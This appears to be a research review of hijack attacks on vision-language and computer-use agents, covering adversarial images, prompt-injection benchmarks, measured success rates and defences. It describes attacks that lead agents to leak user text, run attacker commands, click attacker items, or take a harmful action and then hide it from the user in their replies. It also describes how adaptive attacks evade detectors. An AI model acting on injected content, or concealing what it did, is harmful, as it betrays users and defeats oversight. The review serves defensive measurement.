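min over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of −Σₖ log P(yₖ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here x is the image, δ the change to it, ε the budget and q the user's request. The target text consists of tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. Projected gradient descent works for this attack as it does for attacks on classifiers, even though the target is a chain of tokens instead of a single label.

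Long target texts are harder to elicit. If a model gives each of 33 tokens a probability of 99% and samples from its probabilities, the whole text appears 72% of the time (0.99³³). If the model always picks the most likely token instead, the text appears every time.

Attackers had far more control through images than through text in the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues. Text attacks made Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. Image attacks with full access to the model succeeded in every case against three open vision-language models, Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. A case counted as a success if the attack worked within 500 steps of refining the image. The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, but the changes it needed were small. The average total distance from the original image was 0.86 for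 LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others, so some designs are easier to fool.

In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues used adversarial images to steer a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA towards four goals: repeating a fixed message, leaking the user's text through an email command, answering harmful requests and making a false statement. They had full access to the model, and every type of attack succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. One image could work for many requests, including ones the attacker had not used when making it.

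Bailey and colleagues also forecast that the problem could remain unsolved for years if vision-language models were as difficult to protect as image classifiers. They based this on the best CIFAR-10 score, which had risen by only 4.8 points between October 2020 and August 2023. It has risen by only another three points since then.

### Hijacking a web agent with one picture

On a web page, an attacker usually controls only a small part of what the model sees. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 attack tasks for agents on shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. In its image attacks, the attacker could change one picture, which filled less than 5% of the page, by up to 16/256 of the brightness range.

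The agents ran on GPT-4V and GPT-4o, two closed OpenAI models, but also used a small open model to caption images. The attacker had full access only to this captioner. By making it write misleading captions, Wu and colleagues hijacked the GPT-4V agent in 67% of attempts and the GPT-4o agent in 31%. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, so GPT-4o usually received it, but it followed the text only about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to untrusted text.

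Giving the agent more computation per task had mixed effects. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator, a model that checks the agent's work and can make it try again. With accurate captions, the evaluator cut the GPT-4o agent's hijack rate per attempt from 31% to 25%. With misleading captions, the rate rose to 36%, because the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones. They also tried tree search, in which the agent proposes several actions and a scoring model chooses one. The hijack rate was 26% when the scoring model had accurate captions and 38% when it did not.

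Even when the main model received accurate captions, attacking only the evaluator or only the scoring model hijacked the agent in 8% of attempts. Consulting a second model therefore helps most when the attacker cannot influence that model's input.

Instructions to ignore suspicious text did not help. Having GPT-4o caption each picture separately and override any conflicting text reduced the captioner attack's success rate to almost zero. But an attacker could target GPT-4o's captions too, and Wu and colleagues had already corrupted 38% of those in another test. The check also required many more calls to the model, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures.

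### From the attacker's words to real actions

Agents that control a whole computer give attackers more targets. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) hid attacks in part of a desktop background or in a social media post, covering about a seventh of the screen. The agent ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model they had full access to. They counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the attacker's commands exactly.

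A patch made for one user request and one screen always worked on that combination and never on a different screen. Patches made for 12 requests and 12 screens also worked on new requests and screens, in every attempt when the model always chose its most likely token and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it sampled tokens randomly. Replacing the software that labels the items on the screen lowered their success rate to between 40% and 98% when the model always chose its most likely token.

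*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether the attacker's commands took effect. The researchers made patches for each of five open models, with full access to the model and a perturbation budget of about 32/255, and ran 600 cases once each. The models wrote the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases. The agents' software recognized it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the intended change, such as a copied or deleted file, occurred in 20.3%. The 84.5% figure is the most comparable to Aichberger and colleagues' results.

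Agents varied widely in how often writing the attacker's text led to the intended effect. UI-TARS-1.5 wrote the text every time, but no attack on it had the intended effect. Attacks on the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 had the intended effect in 55.8% of cases. Many attempts failed because an agent clicked in the wrong place, garbled the command or went back to the user's task. More capable agents might make fewer of these mistakes, though attacks on the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 had the intended effect in only 14.2% of cases.

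Liu and colleagues' patches also depended on their exact position. In one test, a patch produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position it was made for and in none of 96 attempts elsewhere. This might reassure an agent's developer, since web pages change often.

However, Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, largely overcame this limit. Their attack, WebMirage, alters one product or profile picture so that the agent clicks on that item wherever it appears. They varied the page layout while preparing the picture and concentrated on the few tokens that determine the click. With full access to six open models and a budget of 16/255, WebMirage succeeded in 91.9% of attempts on average, all on tasks where the agent had chosen a different item without the attack. The rate fell by about two to eight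 points on new layouts.

Earlier attacks did much worse on the same tasks. Han and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' attack to these agents, and their version succeeded in 9% to 16% of attempts. The best earlier attack averaged 17.4%. If only these attacks had been tested, the agents would have looked fairly robust, as many classifier defences once did.

| Study | Model attacked | Attacker's access | Success per attempt | What counts as success |
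|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | LLaVA | Full | Over 80% | Chosen type of reply |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4V agent | Full, to captioner only | 67% | Attacker's goal reached |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o agent | Full, to captioner only | 31% | Attacker's goal reached |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision agent | Full | 75–100% | Exact commands written |
| Liu and colleagues | Five open models as agents | Full | 20.3% | Change made on the computer |
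| Han and colleagues | Six open models as agents | Full | 91.9% | Click on the attacker's item |

WebMirage's rate is higher than Liu and colleagues' partly because its goal is easier. The agent only has to click once on an item already on the page, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents had to open a terminal and type a command.

Han and colleagues also tested WebMirage on shopping tasks with different perturbation budgets. It succeeded in 73.2% of attempts at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255. At 8/255, attacks cause the best robust CIFAR-10 classifier to misclassify 21% of the images it had classified correctly, and a classifier with ordinary training to misclassify all of them. The tasks differ, but these open agents look much more like undefended classifiers than like the best classifier on the leaderboard.

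### Do the images work on closed models?

Most leading agents run on models whose weights are secret, so an attacker must prepare the image on an open model. The evidence is mixed on how often such images also work on closed models.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models. Images that made one model answer harmful requests rarely worked on another. The exceptions were partial successes between closely related versions of the same model. Similarly, a single patch made by Aichberger and colleagues worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision but failed on a fourth.

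On the other side, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, prepared a single image using several models at once and reported that it also worked on types of model they had not used. The attack succeeded up to 93% of the time on some models. Wu and colleagues hijacked the closed GPT-4o without attacking a captioner, by altering pictures to fool several versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with captions. The altered pictures worked in 19% of attempts when GPT-4o wrote its own captions, and in 10% when it used the screenshot alone.

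In WebMirage, pictures made for one model succeeded in 81% to 94% of attempts on newer versions or close relatives of that model, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% of attempts on models from other families. A company that builds its agent by modifying an open model may therefore gain little protection from keeping its own version secret.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues changed what a picture appeared to show, and different models may learn similar links between pictures and meanings. Making a model write an exact series of commands probably depends more on that model's internal details. The picture's size also matters. In a simplified test by Wu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 29% of the time with a 128-pixel-wide picture on a 2,048-pixel screen and 55% of the time with a 256-pixel picture on a 512-pixel screen. Adding accurate text about the picture lowered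 these rates to 13% and 38%.

A success rate of 10% or 20% is far below what attackers achieve with full access, but still too high to ignore. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rate on current closed models may be quite different. Attackers without access to the weights can instead plant readable instructions. Jain and colleagues classified 65 studies of attacks on models that handle images, sound or video, of which 36 gave the attacker only black-box access and only 16 assumed full access.

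### Making the vision encoder robust

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn a picture into numbers that the language model can process. Many open models reuse an existing encoder. LLaVA's developers, for example, took its encoder from CLIP and left it unchanged while training the rest of the model. A weakness in one encoder can therefore carry over to many models, but so could an improvement.

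A developer can apply Mądry and colleagues' method to the encoder alone, training it to produce nearly the same output for an attacked picture as for the original. If the retrained encoder's output for ordinary pictures stays close to the old encoder's, the language model may not need retraining.

Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers from 0% to 44% in one step, and progress slowed only afterwards. Agents whose encoders have had no such training might see a similarly large gain at first. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet result at a perturbation bound of 4/255 shows that the method can also work on large networks and detailed photographs.

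But Han and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, and Liu and colleagues used 32/255. Success at 4/255 does not imply protection against changes four or eight times as large. Training at a larger budget would probably reduce ordinary accuracy further. Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers already lose 7.6 points on average at 8/255. Losing accuracy could be more serious for an agent, because it has to read small print and tell similar buttons apart.

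Some vision-language models resist image attacks better than others. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision questions about altered pictures. Llama was less accurate on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the changes were large. But they only tried to cause wrong answers. Aichberger and colleagues made a model from the same Llama series output commands the researchers had chosen, so a smaller loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will resist hijacking.

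Cleaning up images before the agent processes them takes fewer resources than retraining an encoder. Han and colleagues tried this against WebMirage at a perturbation limit of 16/255. "Ordinary accuracy" is the agent's accuracy without an attack, on tasks it had completed before the defence was added.

| Defence | WebMirage success per attempt | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
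| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

The strongest noise halved the attack's success rate but also made the agent fail at four in ten tasks. Attackers who expected the noise could probably do better by accounting for it when preparing the image, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised classifier defences.

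Han and colleagues also gave the items on the page new random labels at every step, so the attacker could not predict which label the agent had to choose. On shopping tasks, this reduced WebMirage's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 15.9% because the models could not use the unfamiliar labels reliably. Training models to use random labels might restore their accuracy, but nobody knows whether the protection would last.

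A robust encoder would do little against planted instructions, because the attacker wants the agent to read them correctly. A better encoder may even make that more likely.

### Which assumptions carry over

Most of the assumptions behind the classifier record hold for optimized images used against open models. The attacker makes small changes and knows the whole model, and better training faces the same limits as it did for classifiers. Classifier halving times are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how fast such models will become resistant, possibly after a large initial gain. They apply much less well to closed models and planted instructions.

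Agents may also face many attacks during one task, so even a low success rate per attack can add up. On the other hand, an attacker has to make the agent take a particular wrong action, while any wrong label counts against a classifier. The CIFAR-10 ceiling exists partly because some altered pictures really do look like something else. That ceiling may not apply to agents, because altering a picture can't change whether the user asked for a file to be deleted.

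| Assumption for classifiers | Does it hold for agents? | Effect on a forecast where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes only small changes | Yes for optimized images, no for planted instructions | Agents are harder to secure than classifier rates suggest |
| Each input has one correct label | No. Several actions may be right, depending on what the user asked | Mixed. Attackers need a particular wrong action, but training and testing are harder |
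| The attacker knows the whole model | Yes for open models, usually not for closed ones | Optimized images succeed less often than full-access tests suggest, with little change for planted instructions |
| The attacker gets one try | No. Attackers can try again, reach many users and appear on many pages | Risk is higher than a per-attempt rate suggests |
| A wrong answer is already a failure | No. The action must also run and have an effect | Agents are easier to secure, especially if safeguards can block actions |
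| The test stays the same for years | Rarely. Companies update closed models and their safeguards | Trends are less certain in both directions |

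## Measured hijack rates of leading agents, 2024 to 2026

Some leading agents have become much harder to hijack in less than a year. In a test of agents that control a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 0.07% succeeded against its Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Halving the error rate on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard took almost seven years. But the leaderboard has used the same 10,000 images since 2020, whereas tests of agents change every few months, so the evidence on agents consists of several short series that can't be combined into one long series.

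Unless noted, the rates below are for models without safeguards against prompt injection.

### AgentDojo and Agent Red Teaming

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents on simulated messaging, booking and office tasks. The agents work through text and don't see a screen. A low hijack rate on the benchmark can be misleading if the attack is fixed. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search hijacked GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios after a fixed attack had failed in all of them.

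The security firm Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark draws on attacks written by large numbers of people and covers only agents that use tools through text. It measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

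A few months later, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 4.8% of the time, a thirteenth of the rate for Opus 4.5. The figure is from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the tests Anthropic published with the model. The summary gives two rates for a single attempt, 0.1% and 0.6%, so the 100-attempt rate is safer to compare. A Gemini model had the highest rate in the same comparison, 75.6%.

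Anthropic has since stopped reporting ART. The company explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers the model's abilities and risks, that its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. ART could no longer distinguish one Claude model from the next, but it could still have measured other companies' progress.

### A public competition

Gray Swan next ran a public competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools, 15 involved writing software and eight involved working through a screen.

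In each scenario, the agent is partway through a user's task and the attacker controls one thing it reads next, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In one example, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger.

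In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action, which a program checked, and its final reply hid what had happened, which a language model judged. Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second condition, concealment, makes these rates lower than ordinary hijack rates, by a factor of about two for Gemini 2.5 Pro and four for Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus hid the action in 24% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it was hijacked in about 2% of attempts.

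The gap between the models also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5. But of the 37 scenarios in the final results, contestants eventually succeeded in all of them against Gemini and 13 (35%) against Opus, a less than threefold difference. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

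Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know so much about the agent's task. That is reasonable with regard to what attackers know, but the rates average over contestants of very different skill, and a few people produced a large share of the successes. An expert would probably succeed more often than the average contestant.

Across all models, attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool use, 3.1% on computer use and 2.5% on coding. Most models were not most vulnerable on computer use, where the agent works through a screen, but the least and most robust models were both easier to attack there than on tool use. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, was 16.2% on computer use and 8.9% on tool use, and for Opus 4.5, the most robust, it was 1.1% and 0.6%.

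After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A benchmark of attacks developed on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost immune, even though direct attacks on it still succeed.

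### The benchmark built from competitions

Gray Swan and its partners built the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which replaced ART in Anthropic's reports, from attacks in Gray Swan's competitions. The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. By September, it had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Both versions include computer use.

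The table shows how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. A dash means that Anthropic gave no figure for that version.

| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
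| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

Muse Spark and Gemini 3.7 Flash were the most robust models from other companies in their respective versions. In September, most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. In July, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5.

Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% on the July version of the test to 4.8% on the September version. Comparing its July rate with Fable 5.1's September rate would make the rate appear to have halved, when on the same version it fell by almost four-fifths. Comparing Opus 4.8's July rate with Opus 5's September rate would hide most of the improvement between the two models.

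The September results also come from more than one model. Anthropic uses filters to flag requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and an older model answers the flagged requests. These filters are not designed to stop prompt injection, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave them on. On the IPI benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1 in 23% of runs. This made little difference on that benchmark, where attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

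Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% is based entirely on those five successes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time on computer use, 0.3% on coding and never on tool use. For an agent that works through a screen, the 4.1% rate is more relevant than the overall 1.0%.

### Computer use

Anthropic also tests computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The results below are for models with extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before acting. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the technology news site VentureBeat, and those for Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*.

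| Model | Results from | Success per attempt | Success per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 7.14% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 2.25% | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 0.82% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.54% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, retested | September 2026 | 0.18% | 7% |
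| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 2.50% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.07% | 14% |

The hijack rate per attempt fell about 250-fold between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, but this comparison is based on very few scenarios. All of Opus 5's failures in July were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded. With only 14 scenarios tested, the true share of scenarios in which it can be hijacked could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about a third. Fable 5.1 has a lower rate per attempt than Opus 5 but a higher rate per scenario, because its two failures in 2,800 attempts were in different scenarios. Opus 4.8 was answering in one of those two failures.

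Gray Swan also found that its earlier tests had mislabelled some runs of Claude 5 models as "without thinking" when the models had used thinking. After the correction, Opus 5's attack success rate without thinking rose from 0.39% to 3.57% per attempt, about 20 times its rate with thinking. This fits OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning can make a model harder to attack. But in Anthropic's July browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with thinking (31.5% of attempts) than without (17.8%).

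### Browser use

Anthropic builds its own browser test. Professional attackers write the attacks, which agents encounter in screenshots or page text, and a program checks whether each attack worked. The test has changed repeatedly. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attacker succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against both Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 12.0% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. Anthropic later tested Mythos Preview in 148 environments, and attackers succeeded in one.

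The next two versions had 129 and 110 environments, with 10 attempts per environment. Each environment counts as one scenario in the table. All the models ran with thinking enabled.

| Model | July, per attempt | July, per scenario | September, per attempt | September, per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 63% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 6.04% | 16% |
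| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 9% | 2.09% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 7% | 0.28% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 2.64% | 9% |

In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across the 129 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Without those safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.7% of attempts.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, yet Mythos 5 had a hijack rate of 29.7% in July and Fable 5 had a rate of 6.04% in September. The September test allowed older models to step in, but the usual substitute for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, which had done even worse than Mythos 5 in July. Most of the fivefold drop therefore probably comes from the change of test environments, and it does not show that the underlying model improved.

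Substitution had a large effect on Fable 5.1's browser result. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and Opus 5 in another 5%, and together these attempts account for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts involving Opus 4.8, but in only about 0.9% of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. Fable 5.1 itself may therefore be more robust than Opus 5 in a browser, despite its higher overall attack success rate. But the two groups are not strictly comparable, because the filters determine which attempts go to the older model, and those may contain the more dangerous attacks.

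### Newer and more capable models are not always safer

In computer-use tasks, 0.43% of attempts to hijack Mythos Preview succeeded, compared with 7.14% for Opus 4.8, which came out later. The measured rate was also higher for the later model in coding. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. In Anthropic's July results, 7.03% of attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 in coding tasks succeeded, although the attacks may have become stronger in between.

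Sonnet 5 is less capable than Fable 5, but its hijack rate on the September browser test was about a twentieth of Fable 5's. On the July version of the IPI benchmark, however, Sonnet 5 was slightly easier to hijack than Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8's browser rate was more than 30 times as high as Sonnet 5's. Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark when Anthropic released it, but attackers hijacked it in more than half of the browser scenarios in July. A single test can therefore give the wrong impression of a model, and the browser and computer-use results matter most for vision-language agents.

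Dziemian and colleagues compared the competition results with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across companies, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model, both scored around 85% on the questions, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The pattern was more regular within a family. Attackers succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

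This differs from the history of image classifiers, where larger networks and more training data produced most of the gains. It also makes hijack rates harder to forecast, because a developer's training choices can raise or lower them from one release to the next. But a developer may be able to fix a weak model without waiting for a more capable one.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

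In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. If the improvement also holds against new attacks, it would be further evidence that robustness does not require the largest models. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than the OpenAI and Google models in the IPI table.

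### Attacks made for earlier models

Evaluators usually test a new model with attacks developed against older ones. Gray Swan trains its coding attacker on earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest. The attacks in the September browser test were developed against Claude Opus 4.7. These attacks are static for the new model, even if their makers adapted them to its predecessors.

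This probably exaggerates progress. Opus 4.8 is a close successor to Opus 4.7, so attacks written for one are likely to suit the other. If the July browser attacks had the same origin, some of the drop from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5 may be because the attacks suited the newer model less well. The IPI benchmark has the same problem. Anthropic notes that models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the resulting attacks, and in September it reported only models that had not been targets. That makes the comparison fairer, but every reported score is therefore for a model the attackers had never seen.

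In the coding tests, hijack rates depended heavily on the attacker. In July, Shade hijacked Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts. In September the rate was 2.68%, with Opus 4.8 answering more than half of the requests. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, even though Opus 5's weights had not changed. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate against the stronger attacker, at 19.47%, still about 65 times its rate against the older one.

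Fable 5.1's hijack rate against the stronger attacker was 56.87%, but none of the 2,826 requests it answered itself led to a hijack. Every successful attack came when Opus 4.8 was answering. Fable 5.1 may be very robust, or the filters may have already passed the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8. The 56.87% rate describes the combined system, which is what a user would have had.

Other features of these tests make attacks easier than they would be in practice. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic selects browser environments in which the agent always encounters the attack. Real attackers usually don't know what an agent is doing, and repeated failures may give them away. Measured hijack rates could therefore be higher or lower than real-world rates, and they have probably fallen faster.

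Letting people attack the newest model directly would help separate these effects. Anthropic paid outsiders who found successful attacks on some earlier models, but it was still setting up such a programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's results.

Gray Swan's competitions may also help developers improve their scores. Gray Swan gives participating companies the attacks that worked on their own models and on open models so that they can fix the weaknesses. Later models may then resist familiar kinds of attack better than new ones. Adversarial training likewise helped classifiers mainly against the attacks they had trained on.

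### What other companies disclose

Most of the history above comes from Anthropic because other leading developers publish much less. VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed about the models they had available in spring 2026:

| Company and models | Tests of prompt injection | Repeated attempts reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser use | Yes |
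| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | One internal test of links to outside services, using known attacks | No |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None published | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | No |

OpenAI's score covers only known attacks on a single type of task, so it is weak evidence of how agents would fare against a persistent attacker or when reading screens. Meta tested on AgentDojo, which makes its results easier to reproduce but does not cover screens either. Companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so the fast decline in Anthropic's rates may not be typical of the industry.

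Gray Swan's tests offer some evidence about OpenAI's and Google's models. On the July version of the IPI benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had a hijack rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, barely below the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. Google's models improved more. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But contestants had attacked only the older model directly, which gave the newer one an advantage.

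Comparisons between companies have another weakness. Gray Swan tests Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection but tests competitors through their public services, which may include such safeguards. If they do, the difference between the underlying models is even larger than the published rates suggest. But Anthropic publishes the largest comparisons in its system cards, and it chooses which benchmarks to report and when to retire them.

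## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the agent's defences

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that attacks tailored to an agent's defences succeeded about 92% of the time. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that 0.07% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 on computer use. Both figures are for agents that come across hostile content on a screen. The first is more than a thousand times the second, but both can be accurate because the tests used different models, attackers and definitions of a hijack.

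### Ordinary-looking pop-ups on ten websites

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 360 attack pages, half for computer-use agents and half for browser-use agents. Each half contains every combination of ten websites, six pop-ups and three outcomes. The websites include Amazon, Booking, the BBC and Walmart, each with one ordinary user task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. The pop-ups look like human-verification checks, sign-in prompts or permission requests. Depending on the outcome being tested, clicking the pop-up's button starts a download, opens a fake sign-in form or opens a page that asks for a permission.

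A program reads page addresses, actions and server logs to record how far each attack gets:

- diversion, when the agent reaches the attacker's page;
- engagement, when it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there;
- compromise, when it requests the file, types anything into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

If a defence raises an alarm or blocks an action, the run ends. Downloads start without opening another page, so they count only towards compromise.

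The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, which also wrote the attacks. The attacker knew how each defence worked and saw its response to every attempt, but had no access to its weights. It could change the pop-up's wording and the background, but not the theme, the user's task or the button's destination. It had at most ten attempts, including one with the original page. Zhang and colleagues then ran the selected page three more times. The adaptive rates below are the share of those runs that ended in compromise.

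| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, smaller version | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot check) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Image classifier | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Text classifier | 89.3% | 94.3% | – | – |
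| LLaVA used as a detector | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning prompt from VPI-Bench | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Warning prompt from an earlier pop-up study | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Warning prompt from WASP | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Worked examples of caution | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 91.99% across the 11 defences for browser-use agents and 91.87% across the ten for computer-use agents. Adaptation accounts for only a small part of these figures, since the fixed attacks already averaged 81.4% and 78.2%. Most of the defences barely reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks, so the attacker had little to overcome. Adaptation added between 27 and 65 percentage points in only four of the 21 combinations of defence and agent, and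 at most 7.3 in the others.

Fixed attacks succeeded least often against SnapGuard, mostly because it treats screenshots with little visual detail as suspicious and many of the attack pages happened to be plain. Once the attacker used more detailed backgrounds, most of the protection disappeared. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found a similar weakness in a detector that relied on the black borders around handwritten digits.

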